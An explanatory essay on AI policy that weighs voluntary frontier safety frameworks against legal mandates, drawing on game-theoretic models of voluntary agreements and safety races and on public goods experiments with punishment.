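# Voluntary safety frameworks and regulatory mandates: when private adoption makes a whole industry safe

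## What voluntary, expected and required safety mean

Companies in hazardous industries often adopt safety rules before any law requires them to. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known examples are frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a developer tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it does when a model reaches a stated risk threshold. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build such a weapon, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

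A safety framework is usually a voluntary commitment, meaning a safety promise that a firm makes, alone or with others, and that no law requires. A mandate is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. Much of the argument over AI policy concerns what lies between the two. It starts from a question that older industries have also faced, whether a whole industry becomes safe when its most careful firms adopt a safety framework. The industry can still be unsafe even if those firms do everything they promised, because the danger to the public also depends on the other firms.

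### Why careful firms cannot simply lead by example

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and spends two months testing it for dangerous capabilities, as it promised in its safety framework. A rival with a similar model skips the tests and ships in April. Customers sign with the rival and investors follow, so the careful developer has less money for the computing power its next model needs. The public gains little from the delay, since an untested model is on the market anyway.

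This is a collective action problem, because all firms would gain if all took precautions, but each gains more by leaving them to others. The rival is a free rider, a firm that benefits from others' precautions (here, through the public's trust in AI products) without taking its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* both compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do.

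People inside the companies describe the pressure in much the same way. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and according to Axios, signatories acknowledge that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. When Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new releases earlier that year, it said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, treats that remark as a clear example of the problem and adds that OpenAI cut its testing time under the same pressure. But a company that drops a promise has an obvious reason to blame its competitors, and none of these statements shows how much business a developer loses by testing for longer. Wildeford, who takes the dilemma seriously, also thinks that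 markets generally push firms towards safety because firms fear a public backlash.

The usual remedy is competitive equivalence, in which all rivals carry comparable safety costs, so that none gains by cutting them. If the rival in the example also had to test for two months, neither developer would lose customers to the other by testing. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that without uniform and enforceable standards, some companies will cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. But equivalence does not ensure careful testing, because rivals who all test badly can also have comparable costs. A national rule also equalises costs only among the firms it covers, and Fortune (2026) argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies while China, or any other major AI power, has made no comparable commitment.

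### From a company's policy to a statute

Several instruments lie between a policy that one company writes for itself and a law. They differ in who writes the rule, who checks compliance and what happens when someone breaks it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company's policy | The company | The company, or an evaluator it hires | Reputation; the company can also rewrite the policy |
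| Joint pledge | A group of companies or their association | The members themselves, sometimes by inspecting one another | Standing among peers, at most expulsion |
| Government-brokered commitment | Officials and companies together | Journalists, researchers, officials without inspection powers | Public criticism and a higher chance of legislation |
| Code that helps to prove legal compliance | Experts, companies or a standards body, under a law | The regulator that enforces the law | An easy way of proving compliance; the legal duty stays |
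| Supervisory expectation | A supervisory agency | An official examiner with access to the firm | Adverse findings, demands for repair, closer supervision |
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator, a court or an auditor whom the law requires | Fines, loss of a licence, in some cases prosecution |

A company's own policy is the easiest kind of safety commitment to write and to abandon. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it removed the commitment. Wildeford cites the case to show that companies can withdraw whenever they like with few immediate consequences. But Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. Wildeford also describes how companies could be held liable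 under negligence law. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what comparable companies do, so once most developers test for some risk, a developer that does not may be liable even if it never promised anything.

Joint pledges add peer pressure, but the amount varies widely. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that coordinates risk management among AI developers. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas, but it cannot compel anyone to join and answers to no public authority. Peer pressure is stronger at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US reactor operators founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Experts from each company inspect the others, according to the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), whose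 writer sits on the institute's advisory board. The paper *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that such bodies can use firms' own expertise and resources to address emerging risks.

When a government brokers a commitment, officials help obtain the promise but gain no power to inspect. Any force the promise has comes largely from the regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose a mandate if voluntary action falls short. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves in part to "stave off federal or state intervention". The threat has to be believable, and the Los Angeles Times article casts doubt on whether the US government can still make it so. Government agreements with companies can be stricter.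 Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, gives an example. When that committee settles with a company over a security risk, the law requires terms that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

A firm can choose whether to follow a code that helps to prove legal compliance, but it must meet the legal duty either way. Following the code is a recognised way to show that it has. Companies may still play a large part in drafting such rules. The EU AI Act, as Thomas notes, leaves technical standards to private bodies composed mostly of industry participants.

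Supervisory expectations, which are less familiar outside banking, are guidance that official examiners use to judge a firm even though it is not binding law. Bank supervisors have already used their position to raise questions about AI. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks.

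### AI frameworks since 2023

In July 2023, executives of seven technology companies made commitments at the White House to address the risks of AI. Days later, some of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced the Frontier Model Forum. Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators* (2023) noted that the forum planned an advisory board and a public library of best practices but had no concrete targets for judging whether it worked.

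According to Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols*, sixteen companies made the more definite promise to publish their safety protocols at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several companies published frameworks around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and a revised one from Google DeepMind.

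By November 2025 at least twelve companies had a framework, and Bengio and colleagues calculated that the number had more than doubled within the year. Their next full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Both trends continued in 2026. Liu (2026) reports that an executive order in June created the first federal review framework for frontier models in the United States, which was also voluntary. A White House accord without penalties followed in September. By then, Illinois had joined California and New York in having its own statute.

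### Four measures of success

A rising number of frameworks is evidence about coverage (who joins), but it provides little evidence about stringency (what members promise), compliance (whether they do it) or outcome (whether harm falls). A programme can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and about eighteen months later at least twelve companies had frameworks. These counts don't show how many signatories kept their promise, because a company can publish without having signed. Judging compliance requires following each company separately, as outside groups now do when they score developers. Stringency also has to be assessed separately. Each company sets its own thresholds, as Fortune points out, so two frameworks with the same headings may require quite different amounts of care. A long membership list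 can even be a bad sign, because programmes without checks tend to attract firms that want the programme's reputation more than its duties, which economists call adverse selection.

A developer could fully comply with a strict promise, running every test in its framework, and still release a model that someone then misuses. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. By developers' own figures up to mid-2025, attackers given ten tries could still get a malicious instruction past a new model about half the time. Outcomes are also hard to observe in AI, because the disasters that the frameworks address are meant to be rare and the frameworks are only a few years old. Chemical plants, reactors and airlines have much longer accident records, so their experience is useful here despite their differences from AI.

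The importance of coverage depends on how the harm occurs. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 3%, and the tenth developer accounts for roughly two thirds of the remaining risk. Partial coverage helps a lot in this case, unless the tenth developer takes over the others' customers and becomes more reckless as it does so.

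Misuse is different because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, and will look for the least guarded one. Nine careful developers protect the public mainly by delaying misuse until a careless one reaches the same capability. That delay may be short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify outside the developer's control, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

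Careful firms have a stake in coverage too, because the public tends to judge an industry as a whole. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls AI companies hostages of one another and notes that American support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened at a single plant, though some of that drop may have come before it. The Los Angeles Times article predicts that today's calls for regulation will fail unless all the big players support them. That seems too strong for accidents, judging by the arithmetic above, but about right for misuse.

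### Who should write the rules

Those who want voluntary rules to come before legislation stress how quickly companies can change them. Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, values voluntary commitments for their flexibility, though he has doubts about how long they will last. The Center for Data Innovation made a similar case for the first White House commitments in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), arguing that governments and companies can create and refine "soft law" much faster than legislation. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, and that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before a legislature fixes it in law. This position also leaves room for statutes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrides the patchwork of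 state laws.

Several writers at the Brookings Institution want binding rules, because a company that profits from releasing a model has a conflict of interest when it judges the risk. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that "governance must move beyond voluntary frameworks." They propose licences for frontier models, audits by approved independent bodies, and criminal and civil penalties for serious breaches. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the September accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The two camps do not really contradict each other, because companies that can change rules quickly can also change them in their own favour. One camp would see Anthropic's decision to drop its guarantee as adaptation, while the other would see it as a predictable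 failure.

A third group wants private rules with public backing. Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government oversight. His model is FINRA, which every US brokerage firm must join and which can fine or expel its members. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), also favours an industry-backed body under federal oversight, but one that would verify voluntary audits. This is a large difference, because Thomas would require companies by law to take part.

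This arrangement does little to satisfy critics of the conflict of interest. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that a similar plan by Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, would give AI companies excessive influence over how the body works, who pays for it and how it is organised. Thomas concedes the danger of capture but replies that every regulatory scheme faces it, including the present one, and that a government agency can watch perhaps a dozen AI developers far more closely than 3,000 brokers.

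## Formal models of when firms join and keep a safety agreement

Since the early 1990s, governments around the world have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting companies. Economists built models to explain why a profit-seeking company would sign one, and what happens when it can leave the work to its rivals. These models apply fairly well to safety testing, which also costs the company money while other people get much of the benefit. More recently, game theorists have modelled the race between AI developers directly. Models can show what would have to be true for a voluntary agreement to hold, but not how companies behave in practice, and some of the results reverse when a single assumption changes.

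### One company and a possible law

In Segerson and Miceli's model (*Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, 1998), a government offers a company a voluntary standard, and if the company refuses, a mandate follows with probability p. The company accepts if the standard costs it no more than p times the cost of the mandate. For example, if complying with the mandate would cost $100 million and the mandate has a 50% chance of passing, the company will accept any voluntary standard that costs up to $50 million.

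Suppose, for example, that a law would require ten weeks of testing before each release. Testing for q weeks costs the company q², so each extra week costs more than the one before, and it gives the public a benefit of 20q. Ten weeks would therefore cost 100 and bring a benefit of 200, for a net gain of 100. With p at 0.5, the company accepts any standard that costs up to 50, or about seven weeks of testing. Without a deal, the government has an even chance of a net gain of 100, so it accepts any standard with a net gain of at least 50, which requires about three weeks. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between about three and seven weeks to waiting to see whether the legislature passes the law.

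Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the working paper that preceded the article, that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single company. Such an agreement isn't necessarily adequate, since the three-week deal in the example is also mutually beneficial. They also found that a higher probability of legislation generally leads to a stricter agreement. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

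Much therefore depends on p, which Segerson and Miceli took as fixed but which companies, citizens and regulators all try to change in practice. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to keep people from demanding a law. In their model, political campaigns are costly for consumers. In the testing example, the law would give the public a benefit of 200. If a successful campaign costs 120, people will campaign for the law when the company does no testing. But if the company already tests for four weeks, the public has a benefit of 80 and the law would add only 120, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The company has spent 16 to avoid a law that would have cost it 100.

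Both sides may be better off in this case, since the public gets four weeks of testing without paying for a campaign, though that is much less than the law would have required. The mechanism is also plausible outside the model, because *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes weakened the demand for strict laws.

A regulator can respond by working harder to get the law passed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise p, the probability that the law passes, for example by collecting evidence for the legislature. It works harder the more the law would improve on what the company already does. Suppose that reaching p costs the regulator 100p². If the company does no testing, the law would bring a net gain of 100, and the regulator's best choice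 is p = 0.5. If the company already tests for four weeks, the law would add a net gain of only 36, and the regulator chooses only 0.18. The strictest deal the company would accept then falls from about 7.1 weeks of testing to about 5.6.

Voluntary restraint thus weakens the threat that a later negotiation relies on. Fleckinger and Glachant found that it makes society worse off when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off when the regulator can only seek a law. When they fixed the probability of the law passing and let the regulator influence its strictness instead, the company's voluntary effort made no difference to welfare. An earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the government tries to legislate first and negotiates only if the law fails, gave the opposite answer. These models suggest that a mediocre AI safety framework could be worse than none if it persuades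 officials to stop pressing for a better one. Whether that happens depends on how officials respond, which the models assume rather than test.

A company that uses voluntary measures to avoid a law also risks stricter enforcement if the law passes anyway. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) point out in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that regulators can choose how strictly to enforce a law against each company. They may demand more from a company that has already shown it can do more. A developer that expects this has a reason to hide how cheaply it could make its models safer.

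Lobbying also affects p, the probability of a law. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby determines this probability. A voluntary agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the legal limit on pollution. So the basic case for voluntary agreements still holds when p is not fixed, at least with these two lobbies and a single negotiated agreement.

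### Several companies under the same threat

A threat against a whole industry gives each firm a reason to leave compliance to the others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003; final version 2008) starts with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units cut, so a firm that cuts 2 units spends $4. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not achieve this voluntarily, it will tax emissions at $4 per unit. Under the tax, each firm would spend $4 to cut 2 units, pay $32 in tax on the remaining 8, and end up with $64.

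The firms' profits depend on who joins the voluntary agreement (the first firm's profit comes first):

| | Second firm joins | Second firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First firm joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| First firm stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If the second firm stays out, the first can still make the whole cut of 4 units. This costs $16 and leaves it with $84, more than the $64 it would have under the tax. But if the second firm joins, the first does better by staying out. In the stable outcome, one firm makes the whole cut, which meets the government's target, and the free rider earns more than that firm.

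The same logic holds for an industry of any size. Some minimum number of firms must join for membership to be at least as profitable as paying the tax. If more than that number join, a member can leave without ending the agreement, so it leaves. If exactly that number join, one departure makes membership less profitable than the tax for the rest, so the agreement collapses and every firm pays the tax. Dawson and Segerson show that only a group of this minimum size can meet the target and stay together. Full participation is therefore stable only if the minimum is the whole industry.

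It can also be stable for no firm to join. If the government in the two-firm example wants to cut emissions to 12 units, a firm that makes all the cuts alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the higher tax needed to reach that target, so it has no reason to join first. Dawson and Segerson think firms might still settle on the agreement, because no firm does worse under it than under the tax and some do better. But that requires firms to coordinate, and each firm would rather be one of those that stay out.

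Free-riding is also wasteful in this model, though the target is still met. In the first example, the two firms together earn $184 under the agreement, compared with $192 before tax payments under the tax, because one large cut costs more than two small ones. The industry prefers the agreement anyway because it avoids the tax.

Three assumptions matter when applying these results to AI. First, Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax is certain to follow if the agreement fails, which is a stronger threat than AI companies have usually faced. Second, they assume that complying has little effect on competition between the firms, citing evidence that pollution control is a small share of production costs. A developer that delays a model by two months may lose much more. Third, they assume that one firm's extra effort can replace another's. That is true of emissions into the same air, but not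 of safeguards against misuse, which may need every firm to take part.

### An example with ten developers

An invented example combines the threat, free-riding and competition. Ten developers each decide whether to take a precaution, such as an extra round of testing by outside experts. Taking it costs a developer 6 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1 through fewer accidents and more public trust. A developer that acts alone nets 1 − 6 = −5. If all ten act, each nets 10 − 6 = 4. But whatever the others do, a developer gains 5 by skipping the precaution, so without an agreement none of them takes it.

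The model can also include a joint programme that takes effect only if the number of developers that join reaches a participation threshold, T. If fewer join, the programme lapses and a mandate follows with probability p. The mandate makes all ten developers take the precaution, but in a clumsy form that costs each 12, so each ends up with 10 − 12 = −2. If the programme lapses and no mandate follows, each gets 0. In a programme with exactly T members, a member therefore gets T − 6 if it stays and an average of −2p if it leaves.

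With T at 5, a member gets −1 by staying. It stays only if −2p is no better, so p must be at least 0.5. The five outsiders get 5 each without paying anything. None of them wants to join, because a sixth member would get 0. Members lose money in this case and stay only because they expect to lose more if the programme collapses.

With T at 10, the programme holds at any value of p, even zero. Every member gets 4, and nobody can free-ride because a single departure ends the programme. However, a single refusal also prevents it from starting. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of refusing for its own reasons, all ten sign only about 60% of the time. Costs may also differ between developers. If the precaution costs one of them 11 instead of 6, that developer gets −1 by joining, and it signs only if p is at least 0.5. Reluctant companies may then shape the terms for everyone. Manzini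 (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled negotiations between a regulator and several firms and found similarly that the toughest firm essentially determines the outcome.

The example leaves out competition for customers. Suppose that each member loses 0.5 in sales for every developer that stays outside. With T at 5, a member now gets −1 − 2.5 = −3.5, which is worse than the mandate, so the programme fails even if the mandate is certain. The table compares the two versions at different thresholds, assuming that a member stays when it is indifferent.

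| Threshold T | Member's payoff | Lowest p that keeps members in | Outsider's payoff | Member's payoff with lost sales | Lowest p with lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 4 | −5 | fails at any p |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 5 | −3.5 | fails at any p |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | no outsiders | 4 | 0 |

Six members can keep an agreement without the threat of a mandate if they lose no sales to outsiders. If they do lose sales, they stay together only if a mandate is certain to follow failure, and only programmes with eight or more members can last without a threat. This formalises the argument for competitive equivalence. Members can tolerate a few outsiders who only share the benefits much more easily than outsiders who also take their customers.

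The sharp threshold matters as much as the size of the threat. In the example, the government accepts a programme with five members and may legislate if there are only four, so each of the five knows that leaving would end the programme. A real legislature is unlikely to set such an exact threshold. Suppose instead that the programme continues at any size and each member lowers the chance of a mandate by ten percentage points, from certain with no members to zero with ten. Leaving then saves a developer 6 and raises the chance of a mandate by only ten percentage points. Even without lost sales, every member does better by leaving, however many others there are, so the programme ends up with no members. Policymakers who want a regulatory threat to support a voluntary programme therefore need to say in advance how much participation is enough, and companies need to believe them.

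Suppose instead that the mandate is well designed and costs each developer 6, no more than the voluntary precaution. Everyone then gets 4 under the mandate. The five members of a programme with T at 5 would each be better off by 5, while each of the five outsiders would lose 1. Careful companies may therefore, purely out of self-interest, ask for a law that careless ones oppose. A low-cost mandate also stops working as a threat, since a member that leaves the five-firm programme now has a chance of getting 4 instead of −1. Dawson and Segerson similarly find that when the threat is an efficient regulation instead of a tax, only full participation is stable, and the industry then gains nothing by acting voluntarily.

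### When the first to finish wins

In these models a company that takes precautions pays more than its rivals, but the companies are not racing each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team finishes first. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

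A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI comes first and is safe, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's safe AI comes first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's equilibrium safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead. If e is 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will overtake if it can. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.3. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.2, where the second team could not overtake even with no safety at all, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.4, because the second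 team would get an expected payoff of 0.2 either by losing or by overtaking at a safety level of 0.2. If e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

Adding teams makes things worse because it shrinks the leader's expected lead. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range, the average gap between the two best teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Less intuitively, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about their own capabilities and those of others. We can calculate the size of the effect for two teams, with e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 4. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 8%. If each knows both, it is about 23%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind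 has to cut safety almost to nothing, while a team that can't see its rival cuts less.

This is a reason for caution about publishing how capable a new model is, since rivals can also use the figures to judge how close the race is. But the result concerns only information about capability. Outside testing and audits would let teams check how carefully others are working and make agreements that depend on it, which the model doesn't allow. The effect also depends on how much skill matters. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster in the same example is 50% when teams know nothing and about 67% in both other cases, so learning about the rival adds no further danger. The model also assumes a single prize for whoever is first, and the pressure is weaker where second place is still worth a good deal.

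### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers that can sign a binding safety pledge. They advance step by step towards a large prize, which they share if they reach the goal at the same time. Taking precautions costs money at each step. A developer that skips them moves faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risks a disaster that would wipe out its own gains.

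With the parameters of that example and a 50% risk of disaster, the formulas give a developer the following average payoff per step:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 76 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it leaves both developers with 38.5 instead of 51.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to changes in the four payoffs: a higher value for mutual cooperation (the 51), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0.6), a smaller gain for one that exploits it (the 76) and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 38.5). For example, joint safety research could raise the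 value of mutual cooperation, and outside oversight could lower the gain from exploiting others.

But building trust between companies helps only once something else, such as the danger itself or a penalty, has made it unattractive to exploit a careful rival. With the payoffs in the table, a developer gains by skipping precautions even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. If the risk of disaster is 70%, skipping precautions against a careful rival yields a payoff of only about 46, and a developer does best by being careful if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will be too.

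Han and colleagues then model a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on s, the speed of a developer that skips precautions relative to one that takes them. Two developers together do better with precautions once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, but precautions spread without outside help only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where precautions would be better for both developers but skipping them spreads instead.

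The dilemma zone is widest when precautions take little extra time. If skipping them makes a developer only 5% faster (s = 1.05), the zone runs from about 5% to 68%. The short delay is easily worth accepting for the two developers jointly, but either could still win the whole prize by skipping precautions and getting slightly ahead.

One possible remedy is a penalty for everyone who skips precautions. In the model, a penalty slows the offender down. A competitor may impose it, and then loses some speed itself, or an outside institution may do so. Han and colleagues found two conditions in which penalties on everyone do worse than penalties on those who have signed a pledge:

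- When the risk is below the dilemma zone and penalties are strong and cheap to impose, they suppress fast development that would have been better for both developers. The paper calls this over-regulation.
- When the risk is inside the dilemma zone and a competitor that punishes loses about as much speed as the offender, many developers still skip precautions.

With a pledge, the penalty applies only to developers that sign and then skip precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it, and one that refuses can skip precautions without penalty. The model includes five types of developer, three of which sign. The first takes precautions and punishes signers that don't, the second takes precautions but leaves punishment to others, and the third skips precautions. Of the two types that refuse to sign, one skips precautions and the other takes them anyway.

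When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse and move fast come to dominate, which is the better outcome for the two racers. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that sign and punish dominate. At higher risks, most developers take precautions without signing anything. The pledge therefore leads to roughly the right behaviour at each level of risk, even if the authority behind it does not know the level. This is its main advantage over a penalty on everyone, because regulators rarely know the risk of a new technology until many people are using it.

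The pledge works in the dilemma zone because its signatories take precautions only with each other. A signatory that punishes will skip precautions when it meets a developer that has refused to sign. At a risk of 50%, each then gets a payoff of 38.5, while two signatories get 51 each, so a developer gains nothing by refusing. A company that promised to take precautions whatever its rivals did would get 0.6 against such a developer. The model therefore supports conditional promises, which some AI companies have written into their own policies. But the condition puts everyone else at greater risk, because a single developer's refusal to sign leads the signatories to skip precautions too.

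The penalty has to slow the cheat more than it slows the developer that imposes it. In the more favourable case that Han and colleagues examine, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. If punishing slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops and some cheats survive. Having an outside institution impose the penalty avoids this problem and otherwise gives similar results. A weaker institutional penalty causes less over-regulation when it applies to everyone, but it does less to spread precautions in the dilemma zone.

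These results do not support voluntary commitments that a company can rewrite when it likes. Han and colleagues say that a voluntary approach needs enforcement to be effective, and they describe their proposal as closer to law than to the usual soft law. In their model, signatories can't withdraw halfway through the race, and other developers notice at once when someone skips precautions. Real developers do most of their safety work out of sight, so a pledge between them would need some form of external audit before anyone could impose a penalty.

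The term "over-regulation" also needs care because the model counts only what happens to the developers. A developer that causes a disaster loses its winnings, but the public loses nothing, which is why skipping precautions can look desirable even with a 30% risk of disaster. If a disaster also did the public as much harm as the whole prize is worth, then with s at 1.5, the risk above which precautions are better would fall from 33% to about 17%. For the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address, the harm to the public could be many times the prize, and a penalty on everyone would then be too strict in hardly any race.

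The number of developers also matters. Han and colleagues analyze pledges between only two developers. They expect pledges to work in much the same way among more, but leave this for later research. In their earlier work on larger races, the range of risks at which developers take precautions voluntarily disappeared as the number of participants grew. When there are two developers, a refusal is obvious and the other can respond to it directly, but a signatory among ten has to decide how many refusals it will tolerate before it stops taking precautions, which is again the problem of the participation threshold.

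## Laboratory experiments on pledges, sanctions and chosen rules

In the formal models, companies care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested whether people do the same, mostly with the public goods game, played for small amounts of real money. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, without seeing the others' choices, how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every player receives 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot.

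If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But if one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player who withholds 20 tokens gains 12, and each of the others loses 8. Developers face the same collective action problem over safety testing.

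### Cooperation with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used these payoffs with 112 students at the University of Zurich. Each student played ten rounds of the plain game and ten rounds with an extra stage, in which players saw what each member of their group had given and could pay to punish one another. Some sessions reshuffled the groups after every round, while others kept the same four people together. All players were anonymous, and none could build a reputation.

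Each punishment point takes 10% off the target's earnings for the round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If three contributors each assign one point to the free rider in the example, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But players who care only about money won't pay to punish someone they are unlikely to meet again. Even in a fixed group, they have no reason to punish in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicts no punishment and no contributions in any version of the game.

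The longer working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), gives these average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same four people | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players gave nothing in the last round without it. In one session with reshuffled groups, contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens before punishment was introduced. They jumped as soon as the punishment stage began and reached 13 tokens ten rounds later.

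The threat of punishment worked because players carried it out. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to cost them about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

The decline in contributions without punishment is one of the most reliable results in this field. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which people gave on average 40 to 60% of their tokens at the start, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. Selfishness explains only part of this. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less. If every player aims for 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 12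 tokens fall below 5 by the tenth round, even though nobody intends to free-ride.

A safety programme could erode in the same way if each company did slightly less testing than it believed its rivals were doing. Without enforcement, the students in Zurich cooperated less over time, but they also could not talk to each other or make promises. A public pledge with a company's name on it may therefore last longer.

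### Groups with members missing

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could punish anyone in their group, but an industry body can usually discipline only its own members. With the Zurich payoffs, three players who bind themselves to contribute everything earn 24 each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. The fourth earns 44 by staying out. If only two players bound themselves, they would earn 16 each, so three is the smallest group worth forming. If the players cared only about money, a group of three could be stable even with the fourth player free riding.

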